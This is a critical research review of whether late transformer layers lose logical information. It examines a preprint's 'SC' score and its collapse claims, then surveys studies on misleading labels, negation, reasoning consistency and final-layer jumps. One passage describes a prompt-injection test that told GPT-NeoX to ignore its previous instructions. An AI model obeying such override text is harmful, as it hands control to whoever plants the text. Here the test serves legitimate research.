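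SC(L) = (μ − q(L)) × s²

An SC above zero means the layer satisfies the constraints better than a random model does. Within one model, μ and s² are fixed, so SC ranks the layers in the same order as q.

Multiplying by s² makes SC hard to compare between models. Suppose μ is 1.0 and q is 0.5. If the random models have a variance of 0.04, the layer beats their average by 2.5 standard deviations, but its SC is only 0.02. If their variance is 1, the layer beats their average by only half a standard deviation, but its SC is 0.5. A noisier baseline therefore raises SC, whereas it would lower an ordinary standardised score. Qwen2.5's best SC is 0.617 and Gemma-2's is 0.172, but differences between their baselines could explain some or all of the gap.

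Miyashita notes a different limit, that SC currently captures only "insulation", the separation of unrelated concepts, and does not directly test is-a or has-a relations. Base Gemma-2 illustrates the problem, since the prompt raises its average SC from −0.216 to +0.047 but lowers accuracy at the best-SC layer from 66.67% to 53.33%. In the other four models the prompt raises both, but not in proportion. For mpnet, the best SC rises only from 0.449 to 0.465, while accuracy rises by 27 points.

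### How many conditions collapse?

In the preprint's table of late-layer collapse, "peak" accuracy is the accuracy at the layer with the highest SC. The last column below gives an exact 95% binomial interval for the score at the last layer, which is the range of true accuracies compatible with that score if the 15 pairs were a random sample of such facts.

| Model | Prompt | Peak (layer) | Last layer | Pairs lost | Interval, last layer |
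|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 instruct | yes | 93.33% (14) | 93.33% | 0 | 68–99.8% |
| Gemma-2 instruct | no | 53.33% (0) | 53.33% | 0 | 27–79% |
| Gemma-2 base | yes | 53.33% (5) | 53.33% | 0 | 27–79% |
| Gemma-2 base | no | 66.67% (2) | 66.67% | 0 | 38–88% |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | yes | 86.67% (11) | 73.33% | 2 | 45–92% |
| Qwen2.5 instruct | no | 53.33% (8) | 46.67% | 1 | 21–73% |
| Qwen2.5 base | yes | 73.33% (17) | 60.00% | 2 | 32–84% |
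| Qwen2.5 base | no | 53.33% (7) | 40.00% | 2 | 16–68% |
| mpnet | yes | 86.67% (3) | 60.00% | 4 | 32–84% |
| mpnet | no | 60.00% (3) | 60.00% | 0 | 32–84% |

Miyashita counts a collapse when accuracy at the last layer is more than 10 points below the peak. By that rule, the table shows four collapses, although the abstract reports seven. Three of the four are in Qwen2.5 and one is in mpnet, while Gemma-2 has none.

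The figure of seven collapses could be correct if some other layer was more accurate than the one with the highest SC. But Miyashita also states that the layer with the highest SC is always the most accurate, and recommends using SC to choose layers for that reason. The two claims cannot both hold for these data, because there are only four collapses if the layer with the highest SC is always the most accurate. For there to be seven, a different layer must have been more accurate in at least three conditions. The figure of seven may also date from before the errata.

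Four of the ten peaks are also lower than the 60% that always answering "yes" would score. For Gemma-2 instruct without the prompt, the peak is at layer 0, before any attention or feed-forward block has run. Whether scores fall after peaks like these is little evidence about reasoning.

Even the largest falls could be due to chance. The same 15 pairs are used at both layers, so we can count the pairs that changed. In the case most favourable to the claim, four of mpnet's pairs went from right to wrong and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight. For a loss of two pairs, the chance is one in two.

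The way the peak is chosen adds to the doubt. Suppose that Qwen2.5 had a true accuracy of 60% at each of its 29 measured layers, and that each layer's score varied independently by chance. The best score would average about 84%, and accuracy would seem to fall steeply by the last layer. The real effect would be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states. Choosing the layer by SC instead of accuracy avoids the problem only if SC does not favour the layers that scored well by chance, but Miyashita reports that the layer chosen by SC is the most accurate one every time.

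Qwen2.5 does give some support for a late decline, since its accuracy falls in all four conditions. In Miyashita's layer-by-layer plots of single facts for these conditions, the inclusion score for "an eagle is a bird" stays high throughout in the instruct model with the prompt, but falls after layer 20 in the other three. However, the four conditions share test pairs and use closely related models, so they are not independent confirmations. Miyashita also describes "logic cliffs", drops of more than 25 points from one layer to the next, notably at layer 6 in Gemma-2 and layer 5 in Qwen2.5 with the prompt. These drops are about twice the size of Qwen2.5's late falls. Either the models' states change abruptly at those layers or the fitted projections are unstable. Repeated training runs would help show which, but Miyashita reports none.

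The scores at the last layer could also come from a projection that mostly answers "no". Such a projection would get all six false pairs right, and Qwen2.5's four final scores would mean that it also got five, three, one and none of the nine true pairs right. None of the 60% scores at the last layer can come from always answering "yes", because Miyashita reports that "an oak is a tree" fails there in every condition. If the projection does mostly answer "no", the overlap between related concepts may have fallen below the fixed cut-off of 0.7 while related pairs still overlapped more than unrelated ones. Reporting true and false pairs separately, or trying other cut-offs, would show whether this happened.

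### Does it take both instruction tuning and a prompt?

The preprint claims that only the combination prevents collapse. The evidence that the combination gives the best accuracy at the last layer differs from the evidence that it stops accuracy from falling on the way there.

| Correct pairs at the last layer, of 15 | Instruct, prompt | Base, prompt | Instruct, no prompt | Base, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
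| Qwen2.5 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemma-2 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Both model families do best when instruction tuning is combined with the prompt. In Qwen2.5, the prompt adds four correct pairs to the instruct model and three to the base model, while instruction tuning adds only two with the prompt and one without it. In Gemma-2, each factor seems to help only with the other. The prompt raises the instruct model's count by six but lowers the base model's by two, and tuning raises the count by six with the prompt but lowers it by two without it.

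The gap between 14 and 8 in Gemma-2 is the strongest result in the study. "An oak is a tree" fails in every condition at the last layer, so it must be the instruct model's only mistake with the prompt, and the base model missed it too. The instruct model therefore got six pairs right that the base model got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If differences in either direction were equally likely, all six would favor the same model about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but the table allows many such comparisons, and each appears to come from a single run.

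The evidence that the combination of tuning and the prompt prevents a fall in accuracy is much weaker. Gemma-2's accuracy at the last layer equals its peak in all four conditions, so there was no fall to prevent. The gap between 14 and 8 already exists at the peak layers. In Qwen2.5, the instruct model with the prompt starts and ends at a higher level than the base model, but it loses two pairs, as the base model does with and without the prompt.

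Miyashita nevertheless marks Qwen2.5 instruct, Gemma-2 instruct and mpnet, all with the prompt, as stable. mpnet has the largest fall in the table. It also has no instruction tuning in the sense used for the other two families, so if it is stable, stability doesn't require combining instruction tuning with the prompt. The stable mark may be based on the average inclusion score over the last five layers, which is mentioned in the table's caption but missing from the table.

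The comparison also has confounds. Miyashita worded the prompt to maximise SC but does not say which models were used to choose the wording. If they were instruct models, the wording may suit them better than the base models. The alternative to the prompt is almost no text, so the study cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of having any text before the concept. A prompt of similar length about cooking would be a simple control. The layout is also unclear, because Gemma 2 has no system role and Miyashita does not say whether the instruct models received their usual turn markers.

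The prompt may also work by clarifying what a word means. With Qwen2.5, the score for "a person is an animal" fluctuates from layer to layer without the prompt and stays high with it. In everyday English "animal" often excludes people, and the prompt specifies the formal, taxonomic sense. Selecting that sense will bring the state for "person" closer to what the test requires, but it need not make the model's reasoning more consistent. This explanation is simpler than Miyashita's, which attributes the fluctuation to the model withholding commitment on a philosophically contested claim. Mgnite's *The highlight of our AOP (Algebraic Ontology Projection) research* compares the model to a thoughtful person who pauses before answering.

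Miyashita also attributes the failure of "an oak is a tree" to ambiguity, since "Oak" is common in place names and surnames. But adding explicit botanical context improved the scores only partly and inconsistently. The training relations may be part of the problem, because they include no plants.

### The Spark Prompt

Miyashita reports that cutting the prompt's instructions strengthened its effect on base models. Miyashita measured how much each token of the prompt contributed to SC at the final layer, and used the results to create a six-token "Spark Prompt", which consists only of the opening words "You are an expert tax". Average SC was 1.40 with the Spark Prompt, 1.01 with the full prompt and 0.36 with no prompt. Miyashita concludes that particular tokens trigger the effect, whether or not the prompt makes complete sense.

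These figures do not fit the rest of the preprint. In its table of SC scores, the base models average −0.216 and +0.078 without the prompt, and +0.047 and +0.244 with it. The highest average for any model is +0.493. The caption refers to results for the Spark Prompt, but the table has no row for them. The introduction also mentions layers of Gemma-2 with an SC above 1.5 under the structured prompt, but the table's highest value for that case is 0.172. Perhaps these numbers come from an earlier version of the formula.

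Miyashita does not report accuracy on the test pairs for the Spark Prompt. SC measures only the separation of unrelated concepts, and in base Gemma-2 the full prompt raised SC while accuracy fell. A high SC with the Spark Prompt therefore does not show that a sentence fragment improves a model's grasp of is-a relations. Miyashita leaves open whether a well-designed prompt could replace instruction tuning in a base model. A companion paper is to give the details of the token-by-token analysis. As of early October 2026, neither that paper, a revised preprint, nor an independent replication seems to be publicly available.

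### Larger studies of similar questions

Testing is-a relations on a larger scale is not difficult. One of the earliest probes for them, from 2020, already used 576 word pairs, according to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026). With that many pairs, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They trained a linear probe at each layer of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to tell the five classes apart, with no words shared between the training and test sets. The probe has to distinguish the direction of a relation, because "dog" with "animal" (a more general term) and "dog" with "beagle" (a more specific one) belong to different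 classes.

In Llama 3.1, accuracy for more general terms averaged 66% across the layers and reached 75% at the best one, with margins of 2 to 3 points. For more specific terms, the figures were 80% and 84%. Diera and Scherp conclude that most of the signal is in the middle layers but spread widely, and that the position of the best layer is uncertain. They measured position by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy, and the result was near the middle of the stack. The average would be near the middle even if every layer were equally accurate, so it gives little support to the idea that the last layers lose the relation. The study also doesn't include both the base and instruct versions of any model.

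*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* does compare base and tuned models, but for emotions, not logic. This 2026 preprint measures, at each layer, how closely a model's representations of emotions track valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. In a base model with 27 billion parameters, the measure falls in the late layers, and tuning appears to remove the fall. Miyashita claims the same pattern for logic. In the base 27B model, the vectors for single emotions also rotate between neighbouring layers, mostly in the last layers. This related sign of late change is absent in the 2B and 9B models, so a result from models of 1.5 and 2 billion parameters may not carry over to larger ones, or vice versa.

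The same work shows why late layers need repeated measurements. To confirm the change, the researchers re-extracted the base 27B model's states at layers 31, 42 and 45 twice, with different random seeds. The first run of their test was inconclusive because they had set its threshold assuming that repeated measurements would agree as closely at layer 45 as at layer 31. The layer 45 measurements agreed less closely because that layer was more sensitive to which stories were in the sample. Miyashita reports no repeated measurements at any layer, so we do not know how much the last-layer scores would vary with a different 15 pairs.

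## Do other experiments find late layers overturning correct answers?

Several larger experiments have also found middle layers giving better answers than the last one. They cover text classification, negation, step-by-step reasoning and questions about images. Most measure accuracy, not logical consistency, and most use prompts containing something that favours a wrong answer.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

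Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models labelled examples of a task, some with wrong labels, and read the answer from every layer. A prompt might contain film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and then a new review for the model to label. The misleading version swapped the two labels in every example.

Halawi and colleagues did this with 14 datasets and 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each and read the layers with the logit lens. Models often favour one label whatever the input. To correct for this, the researchers counted a two-class answer as right if the correct label's probability was higher than that label's median over the dataset.

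GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 28 points lower with 40 wrongly labelled examples than with 40 correct ones. The drop was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half the labels were wrong. In tasks with more than two classes, the model's errors increasingly followed the swapped labels, so the examples did more than confuse it.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. The two accuracies then separated at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. They call the fall "overthinking", because stopping early would have given better answers.

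To find out which part of the late layers was responsible, they set the outputs of the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks or both to zero. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
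| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

GPT-J gains about 10 points when all layers after layer 16 are removed, and removing only the attention blocks in those layers has almost the same effect. The gain is much smaller in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the margin of error. But the choice of layer matters. The table's result for GPT-NeoX comes from removing the layers after the 32nd, whereas when Halawi and colleagues stopped the model after layer 27, it beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks.

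They then looked for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, that copy wrong labels. Such a head should attend to the labels of earlier items of the same class. If the prompt lists "tomato: sport" and the new item is "beet", it will attend to "sport". They scored each head by its attention to the labels of same-class items, minus its average attention to the labels of items in each other class. They picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals.

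Setting these five heads to zero shrank the gap between correct and wrong labels by 39% on average across the 14 real datasets, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the labels were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. The selected heads also raised the wrong label's score by 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random sets of heads this difference was about zero. This is good causal evidence that a few heads copy wrong labels, but about 60% of the gap remains unexplained. Part of that 60% may come from the method, since setting a head to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

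GPT-J's early layers did equally well with right and wrong labels, which suggests that the labels had not yet affected the answer. A middle-layer answer may be better than a late-layer one only because the misleading information arrives later. These results therefore don't show that the middle layers filtered out the wrong labels and the late layers used them.

The final answer may also not be a failure. If a prompt consistently labels good reviews "Negative", a model that does the same is following the prompt. Halawi and colleagues measured accuracy against the usual meaning of the labels and asked no logically related questions, so we can't tell from their result whether the last layers are less consistent.

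Three of the 11 models were instruct versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, made by other developers. Instruction tuning did not remove overthinking in any of the three, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. Stopping early improved GPT-J on 15 of 16 tasks and its instruct version on 13, although Halawi and colleagues chose a different layer for each.

Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and found overthinking in BLOOM-560M too, so the effect does not depend on the logit lens alone. Halawi and colleagues also ran a small prompt injection test, in which the prompt told GPT-NeoX to ignore its previous instructions and output "NONE". Stopping at layer 20 again gave better answers than running the full model.

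### The word "not"

Negation is closer to logical consistency, because the same word cannot correctly complete both "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 648 such pairs, made from 162 questions in four wordings each. Each pair had two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", one right for each prompt. A model was correct if it scored the right answer above the other.

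The models were correct on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones, so they often contradicted themselves. Llama 3.1 was right on 95.2% of affirmative prompts and 50.5% of negated ones, so it must have ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in at least 44.7% of pairs. For the other models, the minimum is between 36% and 51%.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether the models ignored "not" or responded to it too weakly. For a prompt P, let

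Δ(P) = score of the negated answer − score of the affirmative answer

sensitivity = share of pairs in which Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(affirmative prompt)

Suppose "dog" scores 6 below "frog" in the affirmative prompt and 1 below it in the negated one. The model still chooses "frog" and gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair counts towards sensitivity because negation raised "dog" relative to "frog", as it should. Sensitivity was at least 95% in all six models.

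This test is easy to pass, since even a tiny shift counts. Replacing "indeed" with an irrelevant word might also weaken the link between "amphibian" and "frog", and that would count as sensitivity to negation. Zhou and colleagues checked that the average shift was larger than for randomly chosen answer words. That check does not rule out this alternative explanation, but a control prompt with a neutral word in place of "not" would.

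Their interventions are more informative. In an "attention sink" ablation, the last position of the prompt can attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no information about the question. Attention can then bring in nothing from the rest of the prompt, but the feed-forward blocks still work. They tried every starting layer, each time applying the ablation from there to the end of the model. They also read every layer with the logit lens, which skips both the attention and the feed-forward blocks of later layers. The table shows each method's best accuracy on negated prompts, with the layer in brackets.

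| Model (layers) | Full model | Late attention removed | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (32) | 50.5 | 67.8 (17) | 53.6 (30) |
| Qwen2.5 (28) | 57.6 | 65.4 (23) | 59.4 (24) |
| Qwen3 (36) | 55.7 | 64.2 (28) | 59.6 (25) |
| Gemma 2 (42) | 49.7 | 66.1 (27) | 59.7 (27) |
| Mistral v0.1 (32) | 45.2 | 65.9 (18) | 61.6 (17) |
| OLMo 2 (32) | 54.0 | 68.7 (21) | 61.6 (21) |

Removing late attention improves every model's score by 8 to 21 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcut heads, which promote words associated with the concept in the prompt and ignore the negation. Base models already have this problem, so instruction tuning did not introduce it. OLMo 2's published pre-training checkpoints show that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered.

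Logit lens results are more mixed on whether late layers overturn correct answers. In Mistral, the answer read at layer 17 is right 16 points more often than the final one, so some correct answers seem to get lost. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the best layer is only 2 to 3 points better than the output. With 648 prompts, the standard error is about 2 points, or nearly 4 if a model treats the four wordings of a question alike, and picking the best of about 30 layers inflates that layer's score.

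Removing attention helps Llama much more than reading an earlier layer does, and feed-forward blocks seem to explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that these blocks, at roughly layers 17 to 25, turn an internal representation of "not an amphibian" into specific answers. Removing attention leaves the blocks in place, while a lens reading at layer 17 skips them. Llama's middle layers therefore seem to contain the information needed for a correct answer more often than the answer itself. If so, the shortcut heads prevent a correct answer from forming more often than they overturn one.

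Zhou and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching, to locate those ingredients. In a run on a negated prompt, they replaced the attention outputs in a few neighbouring layers with those from the matching affirmative prompt. They kept the attention patterns in all other layers fixed and recomputed the feed-forward blocks. In Llama, the answer switched from the negated one to the affirmative one most often when they replaced the outputs around layer 14.

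Removing attention in a window of layers gave the same result. It also showed that removing attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, while removing it in much later layers had little effect. The harmful heads are therefore just past the middle of Llama's 32 layers, well before the last layers, where Miyashita reported late-layer collapse.

Part of the measured failure also comes from allowing only one answer per prompt. Averaging the scores of several acceptable answers raised accuracy on negated prompts by 4 to 8 points. In three of the six models, this was a larger gain than the logit lens produced.

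### A correction that is too weak

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis. They compared answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" in six open instruct models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Their dataset has 105,048 pairs, about half reserved for testing. After answering the original question correctly, the models repeated that answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases, including 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

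Answering "Madrid" to both questions is a contradiction, so this measures logical consistency more directly than Zhou and colleagues do. But few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and some of the repeated answers may come from treating "not" as a mistake.

Yoon and colleagues found that negation shifts the state at the end of the prompt in a similar direction for most questions. When they subtracted the average shift in a middle layer of Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer in up to 49% of cases. In the following layers, some heads reduce their attention to words such as "Spain", which would lead to "Madrid". Others preserve the type of answer (a city), and certain feed-forward neurons promote a default alternative, such as "Paris".

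The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. One head's attention to the answer-related words dropped from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. In cases that had failed, doubling the change that negation caused in selected neurons reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 59%. Models also repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

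Yoon and colleagues present this as an intrinsic weakness, while Zhou and colleagues describe a competing shortcut. The two accounts may be closer than they look, because a model gives the wrong answer when the support for "Madrid" outweighs the effect of "not", which could be described as too much support or too little correction. They differ on whether the right answer was ever ahead at a middle layer, which Yoon and colleagues don't measure. Yoon and colleagues also study instruct models that write their own answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues study base models choosing between two words.

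They also tried to fix the problem by training Gemma 3 12B to amplify its own response to negation, requiring a larger change for more confident answers. On five datasets the model had not been trained on, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss on the original questions. This result also leaves open whether the obstacle was a late shortcut or a response that was weak from the start, because a stronger correction would help in either case.

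In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, an earlier study of GPT-2 Small, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) also located the response to negation in the middle layers. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and copied attention outputs from the affirmative run into the negated one, layer by layer. The effect was largest in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12, and weaker or mixed later. They did not look for a late reversal, and their results don't suggest one.

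Its conclusions about direction are hard to trust because of the way it scores negation:

score = log P(target | affirmative text) − log P(target | negated text)

Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure. But if the target is "Paris", a good model should find it less likely after "The capital of France is not" than after "The capital of France is", which gives a positive score. The 100% failure rate they report for capital cities could therefore mean that the model responded correctly every time. On a second dataset, removing the selected heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755, and in the opposite direction to the change in the main experiment.

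### Disagreement during step-by-step reasoning

*Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* studies models that write out their reasoning before answering, whereas the models in the experiments on labels and negation answered at once. Its preliminary test gave Llama-2-7B puzzles about invented creatures, asking whether a statement follows from a list of rules. Linear probes read the correct answer more accurately as the reasoning progressed, but in the last two steps, probes on middle layers were more accurate than probes on late ones.

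The study then defines a score that needs no probes. For a model with L layers,

internal consistency = (number of layers before the last whose answer matches the final answer) / (L − 1)

The researchers measured this layer agreement with the logit lens, but they had to correct the readings. On the invented-creature puzzles, Llama-2-7B's second-to-last layer gave "True" a probability above 90% regardless of the question, so they balanced the answers at each layer.

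The experiments covered two Llama 2 and two Mistral models on four true-or-false datasets, with at least 500 questions in each. When the models wrote out their reasoning, agreement between layers fell, even though accuracy generally improved. Agreement was also lower when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer than when it ended in a right one.

This suggested a way to improve answers. A standard method, self-consistency, samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. The study instead adds up the agreement scores of the chains that reach each answer and takes the answer with the highest total. If three chains end in "True" with scores of 0.5 each and two end in "False" with scores of 0.9 each, "False" wins by 1.8 to 1.5.

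The study reports gains of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single chain without sampling, but most of that comes from voting itself. Weighting the votes by agreement adds only 0.1 to 1.7 points on average over ordinary self-consistency with the same 40 chains, depending on the model and the style of reasoning. Learning a weight for each layer from 500 labelled examples raises the gain to between 1.3 and 3.6 points. Weights learned on one dataset worked about as well on the others, so some layers seem to be more informative than others across tasks.

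These gains could occur without late layers overturning correct answers. On a difficult question, "True" and "False" may be almost level at every layer, and small fluctuations would then produce both low agreement and more errors. The evidence for a reversal comes mainly from the probes. In the study's main results, Llama-2-7B scored only 51.7% on those puzzles with a single chain, where guessing would score 50%. Late layers may have failed to use information that the probes could find, but the model did not reliably produce correct answers at any stage.

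The researchers suggest a mismatch between layers as a possible cause. Attention to the question and the reasoning steps is strongest in the middle layers, while the feed-forward weights most similar to the final prediction are mostly in late layers. However, the researchers measured that similarity with a probe trained on the last layer's state. The output of late layers is more likely to be in the last layer's format, so these layers would probably look most similar whether or not they lose information. The researchers did not test their explanation by intervening in the model.

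### When text and image disagree

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five multimodal models, which take images as well as text. When an image contradicts the accompanying text, the models often reach the answer that fits the image in intermediate layers and then output the one that fits the text. In 85% of failures the prediction shifted towards the text, and in 89% of successes it shifted towards the image, so late layers can strengthen a correct answer as well as suppress one. A decoding method that restores a confident visual prediction when later layers suppress it raised accuracy on conflicting inputs by up to 9.4 points. These experiments measure accuracy when two sources conflict, not logical consistency.

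### Is a misleading cue necessary?

The studies of wrong labels, negation and conflicting images each include a cue that competes with the correct answer: a swapped label, a word strongly associated with "amphibian", or a false caption. In the first two, removing attention in the late layers improved the answers. This makes sense because the cue is elsewhere in the prompt, and only attention can bring it to the position where the model answers. If the cue reaches that position in a later layer than the correct information does, an answer read from an intermediate layer will look better than the final output, even if the late layers are doing the same kind of work as usual.

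If this explanation is right, late layers should do no harm when the cue and the correct answer agree, and the results mostly fit. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, attention in the layers after the one that was best for negated prompts slightly helped on affirmative prompts, where "frog" is the right answer. When Halawi and colleagues removed GPT-J's late layers, the model lost 1.5 points with correct labels.

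Halawi and colleagues nevertheless write that models tend to overthink with correct examples too, and that stopping at the critical layer helps on most datasets. Their averages provide little support for this. Without its late layers, GPT2-XL lost 0.5 points and GPT-NeoX gained 0.5, both well within the margin of error.

The drop in probe accuracy during step-by-step reasoning is the best candidate for a reversal without a misleading cue, because those prompts contained no planted cue. But the model can produce one itself. In one of the study's examples, Mistral-7B wrote a false rule about the creatures and then followed it to the wrong answer. Miyashita's tests contained no planted cue either, but 15 pairs are too few to settle the question.

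The evidence that late layers overturn correct answers is therefore fairly good for some models when the prompt contains a misleading cue, but weak when it doesn't. A direct test would ask a model the same logic questions and their negations, with and without a cue, and read its answers at every layer. If contradictions increased in the last layers even without the cue, competition from the prompt could not be the whole explanation.

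## Does a lower score at the last layer mean that the logic is lost?

A layer-wise score can fall without any loss of reasoning. The late layers may have erased the information that a conclusion follows, but they may also have stored it in a different format, or kept it while something else determined the answer. A researcher can start to separate these cases by fitting a new probe to the last layer and comparing its predictions with the model's answers.

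| What the late layers did | Probe made for an earlier layer | Probe fitted to the last layer | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased the information before the model used it | fails | fails | close to guessing |
| Erased it after the model used it | fails | fails, or detects only the answer | can be correct |
| Changed its format | fails | succeeds | can be correct |
| Kept it, but something else decided the answer | succeeds | succeeds | often wrong |

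The model has lost the logic only in the first case, and most experiments so far cannot distinguish that case from the other three.

### What the last layers are for

Late layers have to produce a prediction, which may require discarding information. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then measured the effect on a million tokens of ordinary text. The models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy. But deleting the first layer ruined their predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

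From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build features, and probes improve quickly there while the logit lens shows little progress towards a next token. From about the midpoint, layers convert these features into predictions. The last layers remove features that would only add noise to the prediction, a stage called "residual sharpening". The main evidence for this stage is that late layers contain more neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens than neurons that raise it. The four stages are a hypothesis, and the boundaries between them are fuzzy. They are based on models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and on general text, not logic.

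If the hypothesis is right, some probes should do worse at the end of a healthy model. The design of a transformer gives another reason to expect this at most positions. An attention block takes in states from the layer below, so no other position receives the last layer's output. At the word "eagle", that output is used only to predict the next word. A state that predicts "flew" or "landed" well need not contain the fact that eagles are birds. Later positions can still have received that fact from an earlier layer. The algebraic projection study averaged the states of each concept's own tokens, so its last-layer scores come from states used only to predict the next word.

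The argument is weaker at the position where the model answers. If a model says "yes" to valid conclusions and "no" to invalid ones, a probe there can at least use the answer to classify validity. A fall to chance at that position would be harder to explain without a loss of logic.

### The jump at the final layer

The last layer also changes the state more than the middle layers do. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how far each layer turns the state, using the cosine of the angle between its input and its output:

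displacement Ψ(ℓ) = [1 − cos(h(ℓ−1), h(ℓ))] / 2

Their jump rate adds up every increase in displacement from layer ℓ to the last layer, L:

ζ(ℓ) = 100 × sum of max(0, Ψ(k) − Ψ(k−1)) for k from ℓ to L

If the cosine is 0.96 in the second-to-last layer and 0.60 in the last, the displacements are 0.02 and 0.20, and ζ(L) is 18. Shibata and colleagues treat 10 or more as large. On 100 passages of text, the last-layer jump rates of eight open-weight models ranged from 0.48 to 22.2, and four of them exceeded 10. The model at 0.48 reaches 12.7 once the second-to-last layer is included, so it jumps one layer early. (One row of their results gets smaller as more layers are added, which the formula does not allow, so at least one entry must be wrong.)

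The jump grows during pre-training. In Pythia 12B it rose from 1.10, a fifth of the way through training, to 10.0 at the end, and in OLMo 7B it rose from 4.94 to 10.3. An abrupt change at the last layer therefore doesn't require instruction tuning.

A large change of direction can leave all the information intact. Suppose a layer represents a valid argument as (1, 0) and an invalid one as (−1, 0), and the next layer turns these into (0, 1) and (0, −1). The displacement is 0.5, which is very large for a real model. A probe that reads the first entry now gets 0 for both arguments, but a probe fitted to the new layer separates them perfectly.

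Shibata and colleagues nevertheless regard the jump as a defect. They hypothesise that the middle layers do too little and the last layer has to compensate. To test this, they added a penalty on displacement to the training objective and weighted it increasingly towards the last layer. Penalising only the last layer moves the jump to the layer before it. They trained Llama-style models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters, and report better performance on standard tasks with the penalty than without it.

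This is some evidence that a model can work without a large jump. It isn't evidence that the jump destroys information in ordinary models, because the penalty changes how every layer develops during training. Displacement also persists in a Llama model whose developers trained its middle layers to make the final prediction. A large change at the end can evidently occur even after earlier layers have formed an answer.

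### Different tests make different layers look important

Whether late layers seem useful depends partly on how researchers score the model. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy depended mainly on the earliest layers when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy when the model had to write its answer.

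The contrast between tasks is sharper. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, removing later layers from Llama made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, removing certain layers from Qwen3-8B, including the last (layer 35), lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. Disabling a single attention head in that last layer lowered it by about 60 points.

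The last layers help on GSM8K, but a study that used only HellaSwag could conclude that they are idle or mildly harmful. Scores on written answers can mislead too, because removing a layer can spoil the writing as well as the reasoning. If the damage gives each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, only 13% of 200-token solutions will survive. The experiments on wrong labels and negation compared scores for single words or labels, so their findings about harmful late layers may not apply when a model writes out its reasoning.

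### A score that barely falls

Some information about coherence is still readable at the last layer. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 short texts to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B. The texts were based on 17 philosophical cases, such as a square circle and "This sentence is false". Each case has an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control, for example "A square is drawn inside a circle." Lee used a linear probe at each of the model's 34 layers to try to separate the 17 controls from the other 68 texts.

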